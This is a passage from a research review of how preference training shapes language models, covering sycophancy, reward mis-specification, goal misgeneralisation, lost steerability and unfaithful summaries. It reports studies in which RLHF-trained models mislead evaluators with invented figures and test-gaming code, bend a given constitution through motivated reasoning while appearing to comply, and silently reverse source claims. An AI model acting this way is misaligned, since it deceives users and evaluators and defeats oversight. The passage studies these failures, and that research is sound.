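Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This fits poorly with the suggestion that confidence makes a model less likely to change its answer. It does not refute the formula, because p is the chance that the model agrees after the user has objected, which can be high even if the model's confidence in its original answer was also high.

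All these studies count agreement with a wrong answer, which researchers can check. Flattery is harder to measure and may depend on how the reader perceives the reply. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the five main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that existing research did not evaluate how people perceive the responses.

### Penalising agreement

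If the cause is a reward gap, developers can try to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues consider all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did, and look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. They prove that there is exactly one, and that training reaches it if agreement with a false belief costs

λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)}

points. In the first column of the table, the penalty is one point at any β, and it returns the rate of agreement to 30%. It leaves the relative odds among agreeing responses unchanged, and likewise among corrections, so the model keeps whatever else it learned about good answers.

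The right penalty can depend on the optimisation pressure. In the example with one charming reply in ten, no penalty is needed at β = 0.1, but a penalty of about 1.8 points is needed at β = 1. A separate penalty for each prompt would also take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts. That version guarantees only that agreement does not rise on average.

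In practice, the hard part is detecting agreement with a false belief. Developers must know that the belief is false and recognise when a reply endorses it, even if only through its choice of facts. For example, a reply to the coffee entrepreneur could implicitly endorse her forecast by never mentioning cancellations. If the detector misses such replies, training with the penalty could make them more common. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

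### When approval rises and correctness does not

A model can win approval for a wrong answer without sycophancy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when the user has expressed no opinion. They measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after training, on two tasks.

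In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People who had read the passages without a time limit provided the correct answers. Wen and colleagues trained the model twice with PPO, using a different reward model each time. The first reward model was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models on their own prompts. The second was trained on the judgments of people who evaluated arguments of this kind, also without a time limit.

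In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to programming problems that had an average of 34 tests each. A solution was correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, but it earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest. Wen and colleagues chose this reward after a pilot study in which people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with human judgement (0.59) almost as strongly as two people's judgements did with each other (0.63).

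The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had written each response.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
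| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems the model could solve do not affect it. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

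Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most evaluators got worse, including 90% of the programmers.

The untrained model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were consistent and supported by quotations and statistics, some of them invented. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's attempt. The model had never seen the evaluators'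 tests in training, but it had learned to write the sort of program that passes simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness then improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The test for mis-specification requires this comparison, and the result points to the reward as the problem. Comparing the model before and after training cannot show whether a shorter run with the flawed reward would also have done less harm. For the programs, at least, the reward was flawed from the first step, because a program that passed two easy tests earned full reward even if it failed the other 32.

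The task-specific reward came from comparisons by raters with no time limit, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points with both rewards. Giving raters more time was not enough to prevent the rise here, although the two sets of comparisons also differed in other ways.

The study used small models from 2023, hard tasks and tight time limits, and it does not show how often RLHF has this effect elsewhere. It also does not show that the models intended to mislead. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a network's internal signals. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their RLHF model.

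Training of this kind could leave the coffee entrepreneur worse off. She might be suspicious of an obviously muddled defence of the forecast, but probably not of a fluent one with an invented figure for customer loyalty.

### Rewards for length, tone and the wrong prompt

A reward model can also favour features unrelated to the user's beliefs or the correct answer, the most familiar being length. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained on upvotes from the question site Stack Exchange learned to write long answers of lower quality. Singhal and colleagues also trained with a reward that counted only length, which reproduced most of the measured improvement from ordinary RLHF. Longer answers may have been better up to a point, or the evaluation may have favoured length as well. In either case, a higher preference score after RLHF is weak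 evidence that the model has learned more about what users want.

Tone is harder to isolate, because a cheerful answer may also be more helpful. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) rewrote entries from Anthropic's public preference dataset in a different tone while trying to keep their meaning. They tested a 435-million-parameter reward model already trained on this data and found that tone had a small effect. On a random 1% of the pairs, the model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71% after rewriting. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% if the chosen entry became less positive, and by 12% if the rejected entry became more positive.

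The study's best-known finding is that the reward model gave the higher score to the entry that people had rejected in 26% of all 160,800 pairs. An earlier version of the model, which had not yet trained on this dataset, had made the same error on 18% of all pairs and had ranked the other 8% correctly. The 26% was calculated over every pair, although the study's abstract applies it to the part of the dataset where a language model disagreed with the human labels.

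The 26% measures disagreement with the labels, so it does not show that the reward was mis-specified in a quarter of cases. GPT-4 also labelled the entries for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels agreed with the human choice on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got "wrong", compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. On 73% of pairs it found no difference between the two entries. Many of the disputed pairs were probably near-ties or mistakes by the raters, and a reward model that reproduced all those choices would not necessarily be a better guide to what people want. Revel and colleagues also regard confusion within the dataset as a significant cause of the disagreement.

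A subtler fault is a reward that barely depends on the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao and colleagues (2025) separate a reward into a part that depends on the response alone and a part that depends on the prompt and response together. They argue that standard training neglects the second part because it only widens the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected responses. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so a rule such as "the more detailed one wins" can fit many comparisons without reference to what the user asked.

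Such a reward can harm instruction-following in the same way as the earlier one that favoured encouragement whatever the prompt. A simple check is to score the same responses after different prompts. A blunt critique should score well after "tell me why this will fail" and less well after "help me stay motivated". If the scores hardly change, the reward model has learned what good answers tend to look like but little about whether they answer the request.

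### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is always correct. The standard demonstration, from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, involves no language model. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right.

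The reward was correct in every training level and would have been correct in the new ones. But "get the coin" and "go to the far right" earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not determine which one the agent learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists goal misgeneralisation among the terms closely related to reward hacking, but the agent that ran past the coin earned nothing for it, so it was not exploiting a flaw in its reward.

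Neither of the earlier tests would reveal this fault, because reducing the optimisation pressure would make the agent less competent, and there is no better reward to switch to. Changing the training situations while keeping the reward and the pressure fixed does reveal it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often.

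The same thing could happen with business plans. Suppose careful raters check every plan and reward the critique that finds its most serious flaw, but in all the training plans that flaw is in the revenue forecast. The model might learn to look for the most serious flaw, or it might learn only to criticise the forecast. Either would serve the coffee entrepreneur well. The difference would appear only when a user's plan had a sound forecast but a serious flaw elsewhere, such as an illegal lease.

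With a learned reward model the boundary is less clear, because the reward model can generalise wrongly too. It might have learned to give high scores to any criticism of a forecast. Developers can check by using the reward model to score the bad critique of the new plan. A low score would mean the reward is right and the model being trained learned the wrong goal from it, so further training on plans like this one should help. If the score is high, more training with the same reward would make the problem worse.

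## Training a preference, then instructing the model against it

Preference training can make a model harder to steer, as well as aim at the wrong target or go too far. The direct test is to train a model towards one kind of answer and then instruct it to give the opposite kind. In the coffee example, this would mean training an assistant to encourage founders, then checking whether it can still be blunt with a founder who asks for it.

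### Six pairs of opposing values

Dierking and colleagues ran this test on questions with two reasonable answers, so that they could attribute it to their own training if a model became unable to give one of them. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. The questions cover six dimensions that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare cultures. In a question on uncertainty avoidance, for example, a traveller can fix an itinerary in advance or leave the plans open. In one on power distance, an employee who disagrees with a team leader can argue or defer to the leader's experience.

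For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model towards each side. Each copy went through about 220 to 250 questions three times. The team used SFT on three models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4), DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. None of the training questions asked the model to answer from a stated point of view.

In the steering test, the model was given a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructed that following it "overrides every other consideration". A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer under each of two opposing principles. In the recognition test, the model only had to identify which answer fitted a stated principle, but it also had to be right for both. A model that guessed would pass about a quarter of the questions on either test, while one that always chose the answer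 it was trained on would pass none.

### Defaults change first

Well before the end of the first pass through the SFT data, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every new question under a neutral prompt. Steerability also fell, in Llama 3.1 from 88% of questions to under 1%. The results were almost the same for the two held-out topics, work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value across topics rather than just memorising answers.

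The team also removed the answer options and let the models reply in their own words. A language model rated the view in each reply from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 3.1. A 7 means fully on the trained side in the third column, and fully on the opposing side, which the prompt requested, in the fourth.

| Training updates | Steerable questions (multiple choice) | Free-text view, neutral prompt | Free-text view, asked for the opposing side |
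|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the data, multiple-choice steerability had already collapsed, but the model could still argue for the opposing side almost as well as before. Its free-text steerability declined later and much less. After 1,314 updates, the model picked the trained answer on nearly every question under either instruction, but its free-text replies still leaned towards the opposing side on request. GPT-4.1 mini followed a similar course. In a fixed sample of 75 replies per checkpoint, its free-text steerability stayed high for most of training and fell at the last two checkpoints.

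A multiple-choice test alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated the loss. It also records only which answer is more probable, so it can't show whether the instruction has become less effective. As in the earlier odds example, an instruction can keep its full effect and still be too weak to change the answer. A stronger prompt might then help, but it would be hard to write one much more forceful than the prompt in this test.

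### How the loss depends on β

DPO gives the clearest evidence on optimisation pressure. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with β values from 0.5 to 20, where a larger β means a weaker tie to the starting model. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting, but steerability fell from above 80% at β = 0.5 to below 25% at β = 20. A developer could therefore have used the gentler setting to get nearly the same default while leaving users much more able to override it.

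The RLHF results are harder to interpret. At the end of training, Llama 3.1 chose the trained side on 52% of questions with β = 5, 69% with β = 20 and about 90% with β = 50, and raising β to 1,000 added little. In the multiple-choice test, steerability fell during training at every β, and fell faster when β was larger. In free text, though, steerability depended on the length of training, and models with small β ended up slightly less steerable than those with large β, with average scores of 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000.

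An oddity in the training may explain this reversal. To avoid sampling, the team computed the reward and the KL penalty only from the relative probabilities of the two listed answers, so the objective didn't control how much probability the model gave to all other text. At β = 10, the trained models put an average of only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-text replies as malformed. A small β was supposed to keep the model close to its starting point, but here it constrained only the choice between the two answers.

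Each configuration was also run only once, so small differences between neighbouring values of β may be due to chance. The overall decline in steerability is better supported, because it appeared with three training methods and, in Llama's SFT runs, for both sides of all six dimensions.

### "Can't" and "won't"

The recognition test was meant to show why steering failed. Dierking and colleagues classed most failures as "can't", because the model also failed the test, and fewer as "won't".

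"Can't" may be too strong, though. Recognition in the Llama 3.1 runs fell from 76% to 11%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The models had apparently started naming the trained answer as the match for either principle. A strong habit of picking that answer wherever it appears would make a model fail both tests even if it still understood the principles. The free-text results support this reading, since a model that no longer understood the opposing view at all could not have argued for it.

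The attempt at repair supports the same conclusion. The team trained the final Llama 3.1 models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both principles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability had both risen from near zero to over 90%. They ended at 94% and 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. In two of the twelve runs, that default rate fell to 74% and 35%.

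Dierking and colleagues say that this does not prove that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. They also warn that the steering and recognition prompts are worded alike, so some of the recovery may be transfer between closely related tasks. With the steering prompt, the model has to always select the option that best matches the principle, and with the recognition prompt, it has to identify which option better aligns with it. For a model answering A or B, these are nearly the same task, which would also help to explain why the two scores fell together.

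The recovery in free text is better evidence because the model has a different task there, which is to write as though the viewpoint were its own without repeating the wording of the principle. After recognition training, replies to these prompts scored 6.63 for the requested view, compared with 6.28 for the original model. But the average covers only the replies that the judge accepted as valid, which in one of the twelve runs were just 21% of the total.

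The link between recognition and steering is weaker in a second dataset. The team repeated the SFT experiment with Pew Research Center survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 46% of the political questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%. So on at least a third of all questions, it followed both instructions without passing the test meant to measure whether it could. After training towards one group's answers, steerability fell to 31% while recognition rose to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65% and left the default at 90%.

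The fix therefore seems more reliable than the explanation for it. On both datasets, training the model to answer according to a stated principle restored steerability without removing most of the trained default.

### Reasoning that reinterprets the instruction

Disobedience is easy to see when a model answers only A or B, but Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a model that writes out its reasoning first can make disobedience look like compliance. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on simulated preferences in five settings. In one, the preferred responses complied with harmful requests. In the other four, the preferred responses recommended, respectively, the safe option in a gamble, the risky option, an immediate reward, and a larger, delayed reward.

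In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, reasoning before each answer. A scorer scored them, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected examples for KTO, a preference-training method related to DPO. For harmful requests, the scorer was another copy of the same model, which rated how fully a response complied. In the other settings, a response earned one point if it recommended the favoured option. After ten rounds, the models usually earned the maximum reward.

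Howe and Carroll then tested each model on new prompts with a "constitution" in the system prompt, a list of principles that called for the opposite of what training had rewarded. Models from later rounds followed the constitution less often in all five settings. They still worked through its principles, but increasingly bent them to fit the trained answer. In one case, the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the immediate reward. It reinterpreted the principle of helpfulness to suit this choice and dismissed the larger reward, saying "I may not even need it in a year". In another, the model defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead to social change.

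They call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning towards a conclusion already chosen. To measure it, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose during training. One of the researchers also rated 50 examples and was within one point of Gemini on 46 of them. The ratings cover only the written reasoning, so they cannot show what computation inside the network produced the answer.

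The test prompt may have encouraged the effect. Outside the harmful setting, it asked the model to state what it believed was the right response before going through the constitution, which could lead it to defend that first answer. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to follow the constitution rigorously. This raised compliance on average, but in most settings compliance still fell during training.

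This is almost pure surface compliance. The response names and discusses each principle, so it might satisfy a reader who checked only whether it had addressed the instructions. An assistant trained to encourage might handle the coffee entrepreneur's request the same way, reasoning that the frankest thing it can tell her is that her plan deserves more confidence. Howe and Carroll did not test recognition separately, so we don't know whether their models could still have identified the answer the constitution called for. They also ran each experiment only once, on a single model, with fewer than 240 training prompts per setting.

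### When the prompt supplies evidence

Information in a prompt can conflict with a trained habit, just as an instruction can. If a key has always opened a certain kind of chest and now fails, an agent must choose between trying it again and using another tool. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a text game around this choice in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, so they knew exactly how often the models had seen each rule hold and fail.

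In the game, the usual tool works 80% of the time. Each rule also has a fixed chance of having changed, in which case the usual tool never works and a second one does. If that chance is 5%, the probability that the rule has changed is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or 21%, after one failure and 57% after two. On a last attempt, switching is better once this probability exceeds 44%. The table shows the second tool's average share of the probability that models gave to the two tools, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning.

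| Situation | Probability that the rule has changed | Before | After | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable rule (5%), one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Usual tool |
| Reliable rule (5%), two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Second tool |
| Unreliable rule (30%), one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Second tool |

Reinforcement learning made the models respond more sharply to the evidence, because the reward depended on doing so. It did not strengthen the habit of using the usual tool, even though that tool wins most games. This fits the earlier theory that more optimisation makes a model follow its prompt more closely if the reward favours what the prompt calls for.

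But the models had to try the second tool before the reward could reinforce its use. When the games used for pretraining showed a timely switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training cut the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict success from the number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. About 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch, though that number is specific to this game and algorithm.

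The strength of a habit had a less predictable effect. Earlier research suggested that models would keep rules longer if they had seen them more often. These small models did the opposite, responding least to each new failure when they had seen the rule in only 900 games. A rule that appears in more games also fails in more of them, so the models had presumably had more practice at giving it up. A larger model, OLMo-3-7B, behaved as expected. Its habits came from ordinary text, and after one failure it switched from weakly held rules 95% of the time and from strongly held rules 74% of the time. Later stages of its training made it more likely to switch. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not train it on the game because it did not yet play reliably enough.

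A model is sometimes right to give the prompt less weight. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared instruction-tuned models from three families with their base models when the prompt contained a short, unsupported falsehood. The tuned models were much more likely to ignore it and give the answer they had learned, which the paper interprets as sensible scepticism. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), by contrast, four of five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time, even when they were fairly confident in a different answer. The form of the evidence may explain much of the difference, since models seem to accept a fluent passage more readily than a bare substitution. Both results are about factual claims rather than instructions, and a user who asks for a blunt critique is not making a factual claim that the model should doubt.

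### From one-sided training to ordinary RLHF

Developers don't train assistants on a few hundred questions that all favour the same value. Dierking and colleagues say they did not intend their experiments to represent deployed models. Howe and Carroll find it hard to believe that a leading developer would train only on data that contradicts its own instructions. They ask what would happen if 5% of the data contradicted the instructions, but they did not test this.

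The most important omission from both training sets is a reward for following instructions. In the experiments on cultural values, training included no steering prompts, so the reward never penalized following them. The models became less steerable because the same weights handle all prompts, and a preference learned under neutral prompts carried over to prompts that asked for something else. Ordinary preference data contain many comparisons that favor the response that followed the user's instructions, which should counteract this effect. InstructGPT, which was trained on such data, became better at producing both respectful and toxic text on request. The rapid recovery after recognition training also suggests that modest training with stated principles is enough to keep a model steerable.

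Disagreement among raters seems to offer much less protection. For some of their RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues flipped the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. The reward models learned to favour the majority side almost everywhere, and at β = 1,000 the default moved as far as with unanimous labels (93% against 92%). With 45% of the labels flipped, the typical reward gap shrank to 0.01 points or less, but the default still reached 70%. Under the formula for the optimum, a gap of 0.01 at β = 1,000 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A slight majority in favour of encouragement could therefore move an assistant's default a long way, even if many raters preferred bluntness.

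An ordinary dataset may also have gaps. It may contain thousands of requests for a shorter or friendlier answer but very few for a critique with no encouragement at all. If every response the model produces to such a request includes some encouragement, raters have no blunt one to choose. In the game with the key, the reward kept strengthening the familiar action until the useful one became even rarer, and something similar could happen here. Ordinary RLHF might therefore keep a model steerable in common directions but make it less steerable in directions that are rare in the data and contrary to its usual manner. This is an inference from small experiments, and none of these studies tested it.

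Broader surveys suggest that preference training may not be the main problem. *CapTrack* (2026) measured how far the behaviour of models with up to 80 billion parameters drifted during different kinds of further training. Supervised instruction tuning caused the most drift, while preference optimisation caused less and could restore some lost abilities. *Spectrum Tuning*, by Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, reports lower steerability in released models, but these usually combine both kinds of training, so either could be the cause.

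A more informative experiment would repeat the cultural-values runs but add some comparisons in which the prompt asks for one side and the preferred response provides it. Varying the share of these comparisons would show how many a developer needs to keep a model steerable, and whether including them for some values keeps the model steerable on others. Recognition training comes close to this experiment, but it took place after the model had become less steerable, and it used correct answers instead of preferences.

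### Setting a target for the default

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep training from removing a perspective from the model's default answers. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear in answers to questions where several are reasonable. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective minus a second penalty, 1/η times the KL divergence between the model's mix of perspectives and the developer's target mix. A smaller η enforces the target more strictly.

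At the optimum, the share of each perspective s is proportional to

p(s)^(1−α) · q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η).

Here p(s) is the share under ordinary RLHF and q(s) is the target share. Within each perspective, responses keep the same relative odds as under ordinary RLHF, so the model still learns which blunt critiques are better than others.

Suppose the starting model is blunt half the time under a neutral prompt, encouragement scores one point higher than bluntness, and β is 10. Ordinary RLHF makes encouragement about 22,000 times as likely as bluntness. With an even target and η = 1, encouragement is only about 2.5 times as likely, and the model is blunt 29% of the time. The blunt share stays above about 27% however large β becomes. With a larger η or a larger reward gap, this minimum could be very small.

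The practical version, called stance-distribution matching, uses one language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen dimension and to rate the view each answer takes. The method matches the target mix only across all these prompts together, because estimating the mix for each prompt would take too many samples. An assistant could therefore meet an even target mix by always encouraging cafés and always criticising bakeries.

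Dierking and colleagues tried this in two preliminary runs, each with a reward on one cultural dimension and a target on another. In the first, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24 nats. In the second, the rewarded side rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67 nats. The improvement was smaller in the second run partly because the two objectives conflicted on the many questions that involved both dimensions.

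The method controls what a model does when nobody specifies a view, but the researchers leave open whether it also preserves steerability. The coffee entrepreneur has already said which kind of critique she wants, so a better mix of defaults would not help her if the model still failed to act on her request. The researchers suggest combining the method with recognition training but have not yet tried the combination.

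## Released models compared before and after preference training

Researchers can study ordinary training, unlike the one-sided training in the cultural-values experiments, by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. A few open projects publish a checkpoint after every stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), an audit of sycophancy, lists three such model families. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 go from a base model to SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SmolLM3 has an extra stage of training on reasoning data before SFT and uses a preference-training method other than DPO.

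All the checkpoints in a family start from the same base model, so differences between them must come from later training. The checkpoints also come from training recipes that developers use for models they release. But each stage uses new data and usually a new algorithm, so comparing the checkpoints before and after DPO measures the combined effect of the data and the algorithm.

The preferences used in training may not come from humans. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one of the three parts of OLMo 3's DPO data consists of 125,000 pairs in which the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, automatically counts as better than the one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged the 125,000 pairs in another part. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO as before.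 Training on the large-versus-tiny pairs alone produced more of this agreement than training on the judged pairs alone, so the choice of data affected sycophancy even with the same algorithm.

### Summaries that change their source

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), in which Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested a very simple request by asking models to summarise a document in one sentence. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, each of which presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. In one pair, the first document claims that infants should sleep on their backs, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. The first is a "confirming" source, which agrees with what models believe, and the second is an "opposing" source.

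A language model compared each summary with its document. It counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. On 100 summaries that five people also labelled, the majority always agreed with it about which were faithful. The main measure is

FaithGap = % of faithful summaries of confirming sources − % of faithful summaries of opposing sources.

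The gap is the percentage of confirming sources that a model summarises faithfully minus the percentage for opposing sources. After DPO, for example, the smaller Tülu 3 model was faithful to 96.2% of confirming sources and 70.1% of opposing ones, a gap of 26.1 points. A gap of zero can mean that a model reports every claim as written or that it summarises both kinds of source equally badly. The table shows the gap at each stage.

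| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four models. Reinforcement learning then reduced it by three or four points in two of them and made almost no difference in the others. Its rewards did not depend on whether a summary was faithful, so there was little reason to expect it to reverse the whole increase.

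Models altered claims mainly where they had firm beliefs. Across the study's 22 models and checkpoints, the gap averaged 31 points on health misinformation, scientific misinformation and social stereotypes, and 17 points on false facts and wrong mathematics. It was close to zero on contested questions, such as whether immigration lowers wages.

DPO also changed how the summaries failed. Some unfaithful summaries hedge, for instance by writing that a study "claims" what the document says it confirmed. Others silently reverse the study's finding. For the larger Tülu model, silent reversals rose from 2.8% of all opposing documents after SFT to 23.9% after DPO. On the sensitive topics alone, they rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

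Zahraei and colleagues conclude that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible. Their counts don't quite show this. DPO made both of the larger models less faithful, but only Tülu's alterations became mostly invisible. In Tülu, hedging stayed level (3.5% before, 3.6% after) and silent reversals became more common than hedges. In OLMo, silent reversals rose from 4.6% to 11.3%, but hedges, critical labels and added corrections together rose by about as much, from 8.8% to 16.7%.

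A summary that reverses its source's meaning follows the prompt only on the surface. It is one fluent sentence, as requested, but nothing in the wording suggests that the content is wrong, so a reader can't detect the error without opening the source.

### Telling the model to report only what the document states

The researchers tested on 15 models whether a clearer prompt would fix this. They added an instruction to report only what the document states and to leave out any knowledge, opinion or judgement about whether it is true. Faithfulness to opposing sources improved in ten models, stayed the same in one and fell in four, with a median improvement of 8.8 points.

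GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1% with the instruction, which nearly solved the problem for some models. GPT-4o still reversed the claims of a few documents. One document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose, but GPT-4o's summary said the experts had refuted this. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu model got worse with the instruction, falling from 73.2% to 68.0%.

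Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, also got worse with the precise new instruction. When summarising documents that stated stereotypes, it had often reported the claim and then added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, so the model altered the claim instead. Its faithfulness on these documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

### How much of the gap comes from DPO

The size of the jump at DPO depends on the prompt. When the smaller Tülu model had to reason step by step before summarising, its gap rose only from 19.1 points after SFT to 21.6 after DPO. When it had to answer a question about what the study concluded, the gap fell from 26.3 to 23.2. SFT had apparently given this model much of the tendency to override its source, but the plain request for a summary did not reveal it. In both OLMo models, the gap rose clearly at DPO with all three prompts.

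To separate the effects of the training stages, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models on the Tülu 3 data, starting from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the training once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier had marked as related to safety. With all the data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added 12.1. Without the safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added 11.5. DPO was the largest single step, but over 40% of the final gap was present before it began.

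The released 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the same data and pipeline, had a smaller gap after SFT (6.3 points) and a larger increase at DPO (19.8). Runs of one recipe can evidently differ by several points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. These figures also exclude the base model, so some of the gap measured after SFT could have existed before it.

A separate analysis of OLMo 3 7B does include the base model. The researchers calculated how probable each earlier checkpoint found summaries written by the final model. Every checkpoint tended to favour the faithful summaries, but on sensitive topics the base model did so more strongly than the final one, and the preference was weakest after DPO. This supports the view that later training caused much of the problem, at least in that model.

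### A proposed explanation

Zahraei and colleagues propose that DPO data penalise faithfulness to a source. If the comparisons mark a summary that repeats a harmful claim as the worse response, the model learns that repeating such claims is a more serious mistake than misreporting the source. It might then also misreport sources that contain harmless errors, such as wrong mathematics, rather than repeat those errors.

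Their tests support this only in part. Removing the safety data reduced the gap on sensitive topics after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so most of it remained. On facts and mathematics, the gap rose from 20.8 to 25.0 points. They also scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with the reward model released alongside Tülu 3. It gave the faithful response the higher score in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on sensitive topics. The exception was plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, where the faithful response scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs. These responses came from fixed templates. In a second test, which used summaries written by models, the reward model showed no significant preference on sensitive topics.

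Next, they repeated the DPO stage for the smaller Tülu model with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was always preferred. This produced a gap of 10.7 points, about half the released DPO model's 21.6 under the same prompt. But the SFT model they started from had a gap of only 6.3, so training that explicitly rewarded faithfulness still widened the gap. The improvement over the released model could come partly from using so few pairs. They did not measure whether the retrained model had become less capable or less safe.

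OLMo 3's data suggest another possible cause. Larger models seem to alter opposing sources more often. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. If Qwen3-32B also alters claims more often than Qwen3-0.6B, then treating the larger model's answers as better would teach the habit, even if nobody had judged faithful summaries to be bad. Researchers could check this by comparing how the two Qwen models summarise the same documents.

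### When a developer wants the correction

A developer might reasonably want a model to correct false claims. For example, a parent who asks for a summary of an article on infant sleep may follow the article's advice. If that advice is dangerous, a summary that repeats it without comment fulfills the request but doesn't meet the parent's need. A lower faithfulness score could therefore mean that the model is serving the user's deeper goal.

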